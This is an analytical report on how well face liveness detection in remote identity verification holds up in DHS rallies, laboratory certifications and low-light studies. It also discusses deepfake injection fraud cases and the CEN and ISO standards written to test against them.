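In 2023, NIST ran liveness software on stored pictures from a fixed colour camera. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since paid hundreds of volunteers to take selfies with ordinary smartphones, as bank customers do. Its Science and Technology Directorate held two rounds of tests at the Maryland Test Facility, where biometric products are tested on people: the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) in 2024 and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025.

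Each round had separate tracks for checking identity documents, matching selfies to them and detecting liveness. DHS published the liveness results under aliases such as P9, and vendors can choose whether to reveal theirs. Several vendors that revealed their aliases had also passed a laboratory test with no errors, so their results give some idea of how well a laboratory pass predicts performance against another tester's attacks.

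### The 2024 demonstration

DHS selected 21 liveness systems, six of the eight active and 15 of the 17 passive systems that vendors offered. It considered them broadly representative of the state of the art, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks.

Volunteers used the active systems live, from the first prompt to the decision, while the passive systems processed images that DHS had already collected. Howard and colleagues note that those images were well lit and that staff supervised the volunteers who took them. Bank customers at home have no such help, so the passive systems probably accepted genuine users more often than they would in real use.

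DHS wanted the systems set to reject about 1% of genuine users. To meet its benchmarks, a system had to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and accept fewer than 3% of attacks. DHS also reported each system's worst result across phones and, for attacks, across attack types. It counted a system's failure to give an answer as an error for genuine users but not for attacks.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The cheapest attacks used printouts and screens, and anyone with a printer or a tablet can make them. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median system accepted 2% of these attacks, but one system accepted 88%, even though DHS had picked it to represent the state of the art.

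More sophisticated attacks got through more systems. DHS scored the six active systems on both iOS and Android, for 12 combinations. Ten met the benchmark for printouts and screens, but only six did for the two harder classes of attack. For the passive systems, 21 of 45 combinations met the benchmark.

None of the active systems met the 3% benchmark for rejecting genuine users. Their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. They rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over, and took between 22 and 40 seconds. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the benchmark, and the median passive system rejected no genuine users.

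### Stopping attacks and admitting users

Four systems stopped every attack, but none of them met the benchmark for genuine users on every phone. Two of the four were active systems, and no active system in the test met that benchmark. One of the two passive systems was IDLive Face from ID R&D, which is owned by the identity firm Mitek. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that it met the benchmark on both Android phones but missed it on the iPhone 14. The other passive system missed it on all three phones.

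Paravision's system came closest to meeting both benchmarks, rejecting 0.3% of genuine users and accepting 3.3% of attacks. Paravision (2025) adds the two rates to get 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for the runner-up. A system that met both benchmarks would have a total below 6%. By these figures, only Paravision's total was that low, and its system missed the attack benchmark by 0.3 points, so no system in the demonstration met both.

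Adding the two rates is a crude way to rank products, because accepting an attack usually costs a bank much more than rejecting a customer. But the sum helps show when a product may have stopped every attack only by setting a threshold so strict that it also rejects genuine users. IDLive Face had similar results in the LivDet-Face competition, accepting very few attacks but rejecting many genuine users.

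### The whole identity check

An applicant must pass a document check and face matching as well as the liveness check. DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of these three components, and fewer than 1% met its targets for both security and genuine users. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory carries out these tests for DHS, also sells testing as a service and argues in the article that more organisations should buy it.

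The 46% is less surprising once the three checks are put in a row, because a genuine user has to pass all of them. If each check accepted 77% of genuine users, and each made its mistakes independently, the whole system would accept

0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.46

Some components did much worse. On the matching track, the worst system matched no selfies to documents, and DHS flagged five of the 16 entrants for large errors. The median covers every possible combination, including many that no sensible buyer would choose, so the share that met both targets is more informative. At most 30 of the 3,024 combinations met both. A bank that picks three components by reputation, without testing them together, is unlikely to choose one of those 30.

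### The 2025 rally

The rally's liveness track opened in August 2025. DHS meant its results to inform new standards and test protocols, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. The testers used 645 volunteers and three phones: the iPhone 14, the Samsung Galaxy S22 and the Google Pixel 7. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) describes three classes of attack:

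| Class | Effort | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Printouts and screen replays |
| B | Moderate | Masks and cut-out photos |
| C | High | Fakes that need special hardware or cost more |

DHS set a required threshold and a harder goal for each measure. A system met the threshold for genuine users if it rejected no more than 5% of them. For active systems, DHS also measured transaction time, with a goal of 20 seconds, and volunteer satisfaction, with a goal of 95%. For passive systems, it added only running time.

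According to Incode, which entered both an active and a passive system, the published attack rate is the rate for the worst subtype of attack within the worst class, rather than an average. If a system stopped every attack of three subtypes and accepted 13% of a fourth, DHS would publish 13%. This is close to ISO/IEC's advice to judge a system by the attack type that succeeds most often.

Six active and 12 passive systems took part. Three of the active systems were within the attack threshold, and one of those also met the goal. Paravision's was the only passive system within the attack threshold, and Biometric Update judged that only two of the other 11 came close. Passive systems did better with genuine users, with eight of the 12 within the threshold for genuine users, compared with two of the six active systems.

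The two groups may have chosen different trade-offs between stopping attacks and accepting genuine users. DHS published one attack rate and one rejection rate for each system, at the threshold the vendor submitted. If the passive vendors had mostly set their software to let genuine users through, a stricter setting would have stopped more attacks, but the published figures don't show how many more.

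At least five vendors have revealed their aliases, which cover seven of the 18 systems. The table combines their announcements with Biometric Update's reports.

| Alias | Vendor | Genuine users rejected | Worst attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Aware | Under 5% | Over the threshold |
| A2 | Identy | 6% | 0% |
| A4 | Incode | Over 5% | Within the threshold |
| A5 | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| P1 | Incode | Within the threshold | About 14% |
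| P2 | Aware | Under 5% | Over the threshold |
| P9 | Paravision | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Some of these entries are deductions. Aware's and Idemia's were the only active systems that met the threshold for genuine users, so Incode's A4 must have missed it. Incode says A4 met the other three thresholds, including the one for attacks. Paravision says the next-best passive system had an attack rate eight times that of its own, and Incode says its system came second, which puts the attack rate of Incode's P1 at about 14%.

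Idemia's system was the only active one to meet every threshold. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) presented this as proof that it had the most complete solution on the market, and a week later revised the wording about its liveness results. The system's error rates of 3.3% and 4.8% met the 2025 thresholds but would have missed the 3% benchmarks used in 2024.

Aware stressed the classes in which its systems did well. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one stopped every attack in class C. The passive system still missed the attack threshold, so its failures must have come from the cheaper fakes in classes A and B. The active system met the other three thresholds but missed the one for attacks, so its failures must have come from class C.

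For most banks the passive system's weakness would probably matter more, because far more people can make a class A or B fake.

### From the laboratory to the rally

Six vendors have disclosed both a laboratory result and a result from one of the DHS rounds. Each cell of the table gives the attack rate, then the share of genuine users rejected. A dash means that the vendor did not take part or did not disclose a figure.

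| Vendor | Laboratory | DHS, 2024 | DHS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | iBeta Level 2: 0%, 0% | 3.3%, 0.3% | 1.7%, 0.5% |
| Idemia | iBeta Levels 1 and 2: 0%, – | 0%, over 3% | 3.3%, 4.8% |
| Identy | iBeta Levels 1 and 2: 0%, 0% | – | 0%, 6% |
| ID R&D | iBeta Level 2: 0%, – | 0%, over 3% on iPhone | – |
| Incode (passive) | iBeta Level 3: 0%, 0% | – | About 14%, within 5% |
| Aware (passive) | BixeLab Levels 2 and 3: 0%, 0% | – | Over the threshold, under 5% |

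Paravision's results show that a perfect certification score doesn't rule out successful attacks in other tests. Its software made no errors of any kind in more than 1,000 attempts at iBeta's Level 2, according to Paravision's *Software Solution Harnesses Advanced Vision AI to Improve Access and Security*. But DHS found an attack type that got through 3.3% of the time in 2024, and one that got through 1.7% of the time in 2025.

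The laboratory's result and the rally's do not contradict each other. If 1.7% of attacks of some type succeed, and each attempt is independent, a tester who makes 150 attempts will see no successes about 8% of the time:

(1 − 0.017)^150 ≈ 0.08

Attempts with the same mask or the same person are not independent, which makes a clean result even more likely. The laboratory may also have used different fakes. The iBeta and 2024 results are for the version before Liveness 2.0. Paravision says the newer version cut error rates by more than 90%. The rally probably tested Liveness 2.0 or something later, since a second laboratory, Ingenium, had examined that version by August 2025. Ingenium's testers made over 1,900 attempts with 190 different fakes, according to Paravision. The fall from 3.3% to 1.7% in the DHS tests may reflect the new version, different attacks or chance. One success in 60 attempts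 would give a rate of 1.7%, and two would give 3.3%.

Of the 18 systems in the rally, Identy's gives the strongest support for laboratory testing. It had 0% error rates of both kinds at iBeta's Levels 1 and 2, and its vendor was the only one whose system stopped every attack in the rally. Those attacks included class C, which Identy considers harder than anything in its iBeta tests, according to its announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The laboratory result for genuine users was less predictive, since the system rejected 3.4% of them on Android and about 6% on iOS, one point over the threshold. It met the goals for attacks, speed and satisfaction, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, and no other system met more than one goal.

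Identy says its false rejection rate shows that it did not gain security at the expense of convenience. That is generous, because the rate missed the threshold, although it was the third-lowest among the active systems. The system turned away one iPhone user in 17, and a buyer would have had no reason to expect this from the two perfect laboratory figures.

Idemia's software let no attacks through at iBeta in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia’s facial biometric liveness detection technology declared iBeta compliant*, and none in DHS's 2024 demonstration. A year later, at the rally in the same facility, the most successful type of attack got through 3.3% of the time. The rally's attacks may have been harder to detect, or Idemia may have loosened its settings to reject fewer users.

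ID R&D had the same 0% result in a 2020 laboratory test and the 2024 demonstration. The laboratory made 1,500 attacks on a Galaxy S8 Plus and an iPhone 6S Plus, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D passive biometric liveness detection passes Level 2 iBeta testing*. Phones and software changed in the four years between the tests, so the matching results may reflect the company's continued preference for strict settings more than the predictive value of the 2020 test.

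Incode took its tests in the opposite order, passing iBeta's Level 3 with no errors of either kind in early 2026, two or three months after the rally. The company presents this as evidence that it quickly fixes what testers find, which may be true. But Incode did not name the subtype of fake that beat P1 in the rally. If it was a cheap one, a perfect score against Level 3's expensive, hyper-realistic masks would not show that Incode had fixed the weakness.

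In a press release, Aware (2026) reported zero successful attacks at Levels 2 and 3 of BixeLab's laboratory tests and said that attack detection had improved as the attacks became more sophisticated. That implies at least one attack succeeded at Level 1, which a buyer who looked only at the three passes would have missed. Aware's passive system then failed on one of the easier classes in the rally. Both tests therefore point to weakness against simple fakes, although Aware does not say whether BixeLab tested the active or the passive version.

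### What so few disclosures can show

Vendors saw their results before deciding whether to reveal their aliases. Nine of the 12 passive systems in the rally remain anonymous, and all nine missed the attack threshold. Outsiders can't tell which of these nine hold a laboratory pass. It is plausible that most do, because buyers usually ask for one, and in that case a pass was a poor guide to whether a passive product would meet the rally's threshold. The disclosed results look more favourable to the laboratories if few of the nine hold a pass.

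Revealing every alias would not be enough to show whether laboratory tests predict which vendors will do better. All six vendors in the table had a 0% attack rate in at least one laboratory test, so those scores cannot distinguish between them. Researchers would also need laboratory results from vendors that failed, but iBeta publishes only the passes.

The disclosures show that a product line with a perfect laboratory record can accept attacks in another competent test, at rates as low as 1.7% or as high as 14%. They do not show how common either result is. Vendors with embarrassing results had the most reason to stay silent, so the typical drop from laboratory performance is probably larger among all entrants than among those that disclosed their results.

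Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* calls the rally the gold standard for choosing liveness software. Paravision did well in the rally, so its praise is unsurprising, but the rally did separate products that had all blocked every attack in the laboratory.

### Automatic capture and dark rooms

The pictures of genuine users in the 2024 demonstration were well lit. Howard and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to passive software if they were not. In September 2024 they had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on an iPhone 14, a Pixel 7 and a Galaxy S22, in up to three settings:

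- In office light (600 to 650 lux), a staff member guided the volunteer, checked the picture and asked for another if it was poor.
- In low light (0 to 20 lux), the procedure was the same.
- In automatic capture, the volunteer followed instructions on the screen, and an app took the picture once a face of the right size was in the middle of the frame. The room was as bright as the office but had warmer light.

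All the volunteers did the automatic capture, and about half did the other two. The researchers ran nine passive systems, each from a different vendor, on the pictures. Eight of the systems were already in commercial use, and each vendor had set its own system to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a failure to respond as a rejection.

The table gives each system's rejection rate on its worst phone. Howard and colleagues used the 3% benchmark from the 2024 demonstration.

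| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems within 3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Only system G stayed within 3% everywhere. System C rejected nobody in office light or automatic capture, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. A tester with only a Galaxy would have thought it worked fairly well in low light.

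System B missed its 1% target even in the best conditions, with rejection rates of 25% to 44% depending on the phone. Its vendor presumably chose the threshold using pictures unlike these. Some rejections may also have been failures to respond. The other vendors mostly hit their target in office light, where the median rejection rate was 0%.

The count of systems within 3% depends on that limit and on judging each system by its worst phone. Systems A and I had low-light rates of about 5%, so they would have been borderline under the rally's looser threshold. The comparison between office light and automatic capture also involves several changes at once. No staff checked the automatic pictures, and the light differed in colour and direction. The app also cropped faces differently on the two phone platforms, because it used Apple's face detection on the iPhone and Google's on the other two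 phones. Howard and colleagues cannot say which of these changes made system D reject 21% of users on the Galaxy.

### The statistical model

A table of 81 error rates (nine systems, three phones and three settings) does not by itself say how much a dark room matters in general. Howard and colleagues fitted a model that separates the effect of the setting from the differences between systems and phones. It works with the odds of a rejection, which are the probability p of a rejection divided by the probability of acceptance:

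log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + setting + system + phone

The term β₀ is the baseline for a typical system and phone in office light. The setting term is zero for office light, and the model estimates separate values for low light and automatic capture. The system term shifts the result up or down for each vendor's software, and the phone term does the same for each phone within a system. The model treats the system and phone terms as random draws from bell curves centred on zero. This keeps one very poor system, such as B, from dominating the overall estimate, and it accounts for the nine results from the same software being related.

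The estimated baseline is −4.27, which corresponds to a rejection rate of 1.4%. Low light adds 1.40. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the odds, in this case by

e^1.40 ≈ 4.1

Automatic capture adds 0.70, which doubles the odds. A typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Quadrupling the odds nearly quadruples rates this small, but increases larger rates by a smaller factor. Under the model, a system that rejected 20% in office light would reject about 50% in low light.

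The differences between vendors are larger than the effect of either setting. In office light, a system one standard deviation better than average would reject 0.3% of genuine users, and one that much worse would reject 6.3%. The equivalent range for phones is 0.5% to 3.9%. Howard and colleagues conclude that phones matter almost as much as vendors. On the statistical model's scale, the spread across phones is about two-thirds of the spread across vendors, so "almost" is a little strong, but the effect is still large. Their study covered only three popular phones, while remote customers use thousands of models.

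The model applies the same low-light penalty to every system, which does not fit the data well. Low light raised system C's worst rate from 0% to 66% but lowered system B's from 44% to 31%. The estimated fourfold increase is an average over systems that reacted very differently, so it is a poor forecast for any one product. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, probably also overstate the certainty about an untested system. A model that let the penalty vary by system would have given a wider range, but it would have been harder to estimate with only nine systems.

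### Why rejected customers affect security

The pictures contain no attacks, so the study did not measure whether the nine systems are easier to fool in the dark. However, Howard and colleagues expect that operators will feel pressure to reconfigure the software to let more people through, even though it would then catch fewer attacks. Almost everyone who uses a remote identity check is genuine, so the operator hears from rejected customers every day and may never learn of an accepted attack.

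The invented example of how thresholds work, with ten genuine users and ten attacks, can show how poor light affects genuine users. In good light they scored between −0.9 and 0.4. Suppose poor light adds 0.5 to each score, making real people look more like fakes. The ten scores become −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the software still rejects any score of T or more.

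| Threshold T | Genuine users rejected, good light | Genuine users rejected, poor light | Attacks accepted, good light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 10% | 50% |

At the first threshold, 30% of users in poor light fail, so the operator raises it until only 10% do. Because the same threshold applies to everyone, the share of attacks accepted in good light rises from 20% to 50%, even though the fakes are no better and the software is the same version that the laboratory tested.

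An attack rate measured in a laboratory holds only for the threshold used in the test. Incode points out, as reassurance, that its rally entry ran on fixed settings, while customers' installations can be adjusted to suit real conditions. Adjustments may well improve a product, but a customer may then be running settings that no outside tester has tried against attacks.

Instead of loosening the threshold, an operator can ask the user to find better light and try again, send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, or buy software that does not need the adjustment. Howard and colleagues recommend the last option. System G rejected at most 2% of users on any phone in any setting, so an operator using it would have had little reason to change the threshold. Howard and colleagues do not report how often operators loosen their settings in practice, so the size of the effect on security remains unknown.

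## Deepfake video, injection attacks and the tests written in response

The DHS liveness tracks measured how well products resist fakes presented to a phone's camera. Injection attacks bypass the camera, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover them. A European standards body published the first specification for testing them in November 2024. Almost four years earlier, Chinese prosecutors had announced a case in which fraudsters used an injection attack against a government tax platform.

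### Why fraudsters went behind the camera

Passive liveness software mostly looks for traces that a fake leaves when a camera films it, such as moiré or the edge of a tablet. A video file sent straight to the software has none of these traces. It may still contain flaws from the face-swapping program, but a test with masks and printouts doesn't measure how well a product detects those flaws.

When a product rejects 150 masks out of 150, the result at least puts some limit on how often that mask works. The same product has faced no injected videos, and the chance of seeing no successes in zero attempts is

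(1 − p)^0 = 1

whatever the value of p. The pass is therefore consistent with any success rate for injection from 0% to 100%. The FIDO Alliance's tests with deepfakes on a screen do not fill this gap. A product could reject every one of those videos because it recognises the screen, and accept the same videos when they arrive as files.

Injection is also easier to repeat than a mask attack. A mask imitates one person, so the attacker has to make a new one for each victim. The people drafting an international standard on injection separate the effort of discovering an attack that works from the effort of using it again. If discovery costs D, each use costs E and the attacker makes n attempts, then

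cost per attempt = D ÷ n + E

If finding a working attack cost €20,000 and each use cost €20 (both invented figures), ten attempts would cost €2,020 each and a thousand would cost €40 each. Attackers can also share the cost of finding the attack. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post from a company that sells security training, cites MIT Technology Review's reporting on about two dozen online channels that sold stolen biometric data and software for getting past banks' identity checks.

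It is harder to show that better detection of photos and masks caused the move to injection. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* calls injection the new headline danger but also calls presentation attacks a popular everyday method, which suggests that fraudsters took up injection without giving up presentation attacks. The closest thing to direct evidence is the Chinese case, where the fraudsters made still photos appear to nod and blink, presumably because the platform asked users to do so.

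### A tax platform in China

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District announced that they had prosecuted two people over fake tax invoices. Chinese authorities use official invoices to track payments and catch tax evasion. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the fake invoices had a total value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). The fraudsters had illegally obtained high-definition photos of other people, turned them into videos and supplied these to the government system's face check in place of a live picture.

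The 500 million yuan is the value written on the invoices. The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) puts the fraudsters' proceeds at millions of yuan, citing a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The pair had been operating since 2018 but may not have used this method from the start. If they did, the platform would have recorded their fakes as genuine users for up to three years.

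Some frauds that involved a face check were not injection attacks. In June 2021 a Beijing bank customer surnamed Li lost 430,000 yuan, about $60,680, within minutes. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) reports that the bank should have verified the transfer by face recognition. But a caller posing as a police officer had persuaded Li to move the money into a newly opened account, so we can't tell from the loss alone how the thieves got past the check, or whether they had to.

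### Bank accounts in Amsterdam and Hong Kong

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, lets people open an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. One man used doctored images of his own face to open dozens of accounts in other people's names. He took some of the identity documents from social media and got others from people who replied to an advert for a flat in Amsterdam. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that the fraud was discovered because one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man.

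The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. The court convicted him in June 2026 and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a repost of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, gives the number of accounts as 47, all opened in 2025. DutchNews.nl gave 46 when the case came to court in March.

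Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The court awarded just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The award comes to less than €300 per account, but it covers only what the man owed the bank. Investigators linked the accounts to fraud in which callers pose as bank staff and persuade people to move money, and the award does not include those victims' losses.

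It is unclear which control failed in this case, though it is often described as a defeat for face recognition. Brightside points out that public reports do not establish whether the man uploaded the images as files or injected them into a live capture. If the bank accepted uploaded pictures, he did not have to fool a liveness check. Brightside thinks the bank's process compared the two faces well but was weak at confirming that a living person was present.

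In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people over 44 bank account applications that used 21 stolen identity cards. According to Brightside, the group had merged a fraudster's face into the photo on the card. The fraudster could then have sat in front of the camera in person, and a liveness check would have been right to accept them. Only the document check could have caught the fraud.

### Certificates in Spain

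Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (11 August 2026) reported that Spain's national police had arrested a man in Murcia whose AI face mask failed while he was using it to get electronic signature certificates. These certificates let their holder sign documents with legal force, so one in another person's name could do more damage than a bank account in that name.

The suspect allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks at a company authorised to issue the certificates. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that the software briefly failed and showed the man's own face. Police seized an encrypted laptop and linked the suspect to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many registered under stolen identities.

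The suspect made 38 attempts under 30 names, and so used at least 22 of the names only once. The suspect may have succeeded with many of them the first time, or may have given up on a name after one failure. These explanations imply very different things about the company's check, and the number of attempts is not enough to distinguish them.

| Case | Target | Scale | What gave it away | How the fake got in |
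|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, announced 2021 | Government tax platform | Fake invoices worth 500 million yuan | A criminal investigation | Video in place of the camera's picture |
| Hong Kong, 2025 | Bank account opening | 44 applications, about 30 successful | A police operation | Altered photos on identity cards |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Bank account opening | 46 or 47 accounts | A man's selfie with a woman's document | Doctored selfies, route unknown |
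| Spain, 2026 | Issuer of digital certificates | 38 attempts in 30 names | A fault in the suspect's software | Live face-changing software |

Only the Hong Kong figures give a success rate, about 30 out of 44, or 68%. The Dutch figure counts successes but not refused applications, and the Spanish figure counts attempts but not successes. The 68% is a poor estimate of how often such fraud generally works, because one group made all the applications and police are more likely to find a group that succeeds often enough to leave a trail. In the Dutch and Spanish cases the fraudster made a visible mistake, so more careful fraudsters may well have got through unnoticed.

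### An outside test of commercial services

Many apps check liveness by sending the user's video to a cloud service, which returns a verdict. In *Seeing is Living?*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, Li, Wang and colleagues tested several leading services with deepfake videos.

Most of the services had no defence against deepfakes. The existing defences were erratic, and some detected high-quality fakes but let through low-quality ones. A detector that recognised faces in general would be unlikely to make that mistake, so these had more likely learned the flaws of particular face-swapping programs, much as the academic networks had learned the backgrounds of particular datasets. Li and colleagues also got past some of the apps that relied on the services, and the vendors confirmed the findings.

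One weak service can therefore expose every app that buys from it, including apps whose developers did nothing wrong. The results are four years old, and both deepfakes and detectors have changed since, so they are weak evidence about any service on sale today. They are better evidence that, at the time, passing a presentation-attack test gave very little assurance against video that never went through a camera.

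### What vendors' fraud counts leave out

Most published numbers on deepfake fraud come from companies that sell identity checks. Brightside cites two typical claims, that deepfakes make up roughly one in five biometric fraud attempts and that injection attacks on mobile platforms are rising sharply from year to year. It warns that the companies have a commercial reason to make the threat look large and that their methods are not comparable.

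A bigger problem would remain even if every vendor were scrupulous. A vendor can only count the attempts it detected, and the ABN AMRO accounts presumably passed for new customers until somebody noticed the mismatched selfie. In an invented example, a vendor catches 600 injection attacks in one year and 900 in the next, and announces a rise of 50%. At least three different histories would produce that headline:

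| | Attempts | Caught | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Year two, if attacks rose and the software stayed the same | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| Year two, if attacks stayed level and the software improved | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Year two, if attacks tripled and the software fell behind | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |

Customers are much safer than before in one of these histories and in far more danger in another, but the vendor sees only the middle column.

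The reported share of attacks that are deepfakes has the same weakness, because it falls as the software gets worse at detecting them. Suppose a vendor's software catches 90% of photos and masks but only 50% of deepfakes, and fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, of which 310 are deepfakes. The vendor catches 155 deepfakes and 621 other fakes, and correctly reports that deepfakes were one in five of the attempts it detected. But deepfakes were 31% of all attempts and 69% of the successful ones, since 155 deepfakes and 69 other fakes got through.

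Brightside finds it reassuring that several separately run reports point in the same direction. Their agreement makes it more likely that attempts are rising, but it is not evidence about how many succeed, because none of the vendors can count the attacks they fail to detect.

The vendors count different things. "Deepfake" can mean a swapped face on a live video, a still image made by AI or an edited photo on a document. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Persona, a company that sells identity checks, and the University at Buffalo launched a classification of selfie fraud to give the industry a common language. Common terms would make the counts easier to compare, but the counts would still include only detected attempts.

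### The European specification

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, on 13 October 2024 and published it that November. It covers the second of the nine points of attack in ISO/IEC's diagram of a biometric system, at which the attacker replaces the captured data before the software extracts features from it.

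The word "deepfake" blurs the difference between an injection attack method and an injection attack instrument. The method is how the attacker gets data into the system, such as through a virtual camera. The instrument is the data itself, such as a face-swapped video. They need different defences, because a check for virtual cameras targets the method regardless of what the video shows, while a deepfake detector targets the video regardless of how it arrived.

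Testers therefore need more than a single list of attacks. The first working draft of the international standard defines an attack type as one method combined with one species of instrument. Five methods and six species would give 30 attack types. At 150 attempts per type, the number iBeta uses for masks, a laboratory would have to make 4,500 attempts.

Pooling results across injection methods would mislead a buyer, just as pooling photos and masks does. Suppose a product blocks three methods completely but never detects a fourth, and its deepfake detector accepts 10% of the videos that arrive by the fourth. With equal numbers of attempts by each method, the pooled success rate is 2.5%, but an attacker who knows the fourth method succeeds 10% of the time.

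Laboratories also have to rate how hard each attack is. The specification's factors include time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and how much scrutiny the attacker faces. Under an annex, the verdict depends on whether the testers found a working attack and how hard it was rated. A pass of this kind means that the laboratory found no successful attack within a certain level of effort, not that the error rate is below 1%.

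Several exclusions affect what a pass covers:

- Laboratories do no presentation attack testing under the specification, so a product needs a separate test for masks and photos. A vendor may still use its presentation attack software as one of its defences against injection.
- The specification leaves out how well a vendor has implemented cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold keys. Some of the strongest defences against injection depend on them.
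- It leaves out fakes that the system rejects for poor quality. This presumably stops a product from earning credit for turning away bad fakes. If testers inject 100 videos, of which the system rejects 60 as too blurry and accepts 10, the success rate is 10% of all the videos but 25% of the usable ones.

Testing genuine users is within the scope, so a product can't pass by rejecting everybody unless the laboratory ignores that part of the results.

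CEN initially limited the specification to three years and planned to ask its members after two whether it could become a full European Standard. A revised edition came out sooner, and Sweden's standards institute approved its version of *Biometric data injection attack detection* on 16 February 2026, with the same scope and exclusions as before.

### Statistics or a break-in

The international standard will be ISO/IEC 25456, and its drafters started from CEN's document. Members of the responsible ISO committees finished voting on the project on 25 December 2024, and work began in March 2025. The first working draft, also titled *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is dated 14 April 2025. Its editors say the European document was written for the European market, and they want the international one to set deeper requirements for security testing.

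Andrew Hughes, who sits on the committee and works for the liveness vendor FaceTec, told Biometric Update that the group had to combine two professions that test differently. Biometrics testers run large evaluations and calculate how likely an attack is to work, while IT security testers ask whether they got in, yes or no. ISO therefore set up a joint working group of its information security and biometrics committees.

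Both habits are reasonable. A deepfake's success against a detector depends on the face, the light and the software that made it, so a rate is the natural measure. A virtual camera usually gets the same result on every attempt, detected or not, until one side changes its software. In that case, a hundred injections by one method provide only one finding, whether they all succeed or all fail. If they all fail, the rule of three would give a misleadingly low upper bound on the success rate.

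The yes-or-no approach also has a weakness, because the result depends heavily on the tester. A skilled team with three months may find an attack that a competent team with three weeks would miss. The effort rating is meant to deal with this by stating how much work the testers put in, but it is less informative when they find nothing, because nobody knows how much more work a successful attack would have taken.

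### Rules for identity services

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote TS 119 461 for companies that verify people's identity on behalf of trust services, such as issuers of digital certificates. That is the kind of company the Spanish suspect allegedly targeted. ETSI first published the document in July 2021 and revised it in February 2025. CEN lists it among several official documents that described injection attacks as feasible before any standard on them existed. The others come from the French, German and Spanish security authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

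NIST finished SP 800-63-4, the latest revision of its digital identity guidelines for US government services, in July 2025. Brightside describes detecting injection attacks as a control objective at the guidelines' higher assurance levels, and no longer optional. The volume on identity proofing calls for technical controls that raise confidence that a picture comes from a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras. It also calls for providers to analyse submitted media for signs of manipulation. These two requirements correspond closely to CEN's split between method and instrument.

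Rules of this kind require a company to have defences, and it is easier to audit whether defences exist than how well they work. The FIDO Alliance's review of vendors' documents on injection has the same limit. Spain's national security guide on video identification predates the arrest in Murcia by at least two years, but it is not public whether the certificate company's software followed it.

### Defences and their limits

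Trusted capture is meant to prove where a picture came from. Face ID does this inside the phone with its signed camera data. For a bank to verify a picture sent over the internet, the phone would have to sign it and the bank's server would have to check the signature. An attacker who substituted another video could not produce a valid signature for it without the key.

This is probably the strongest defence of the group, but it depends on the phone. A bank that accepts applications through a web browser has no comparable guarantee about the camera, and one that insists on recent phones turns away customers who don't have them. A signature also proves only that the camera recorded the scene. The camera would sign a video of a tablet showing a face, so a bank still needs liveness detection. Trusted capture forces attackers to present fakes to the camera again, and the older tests cover those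 attacks.

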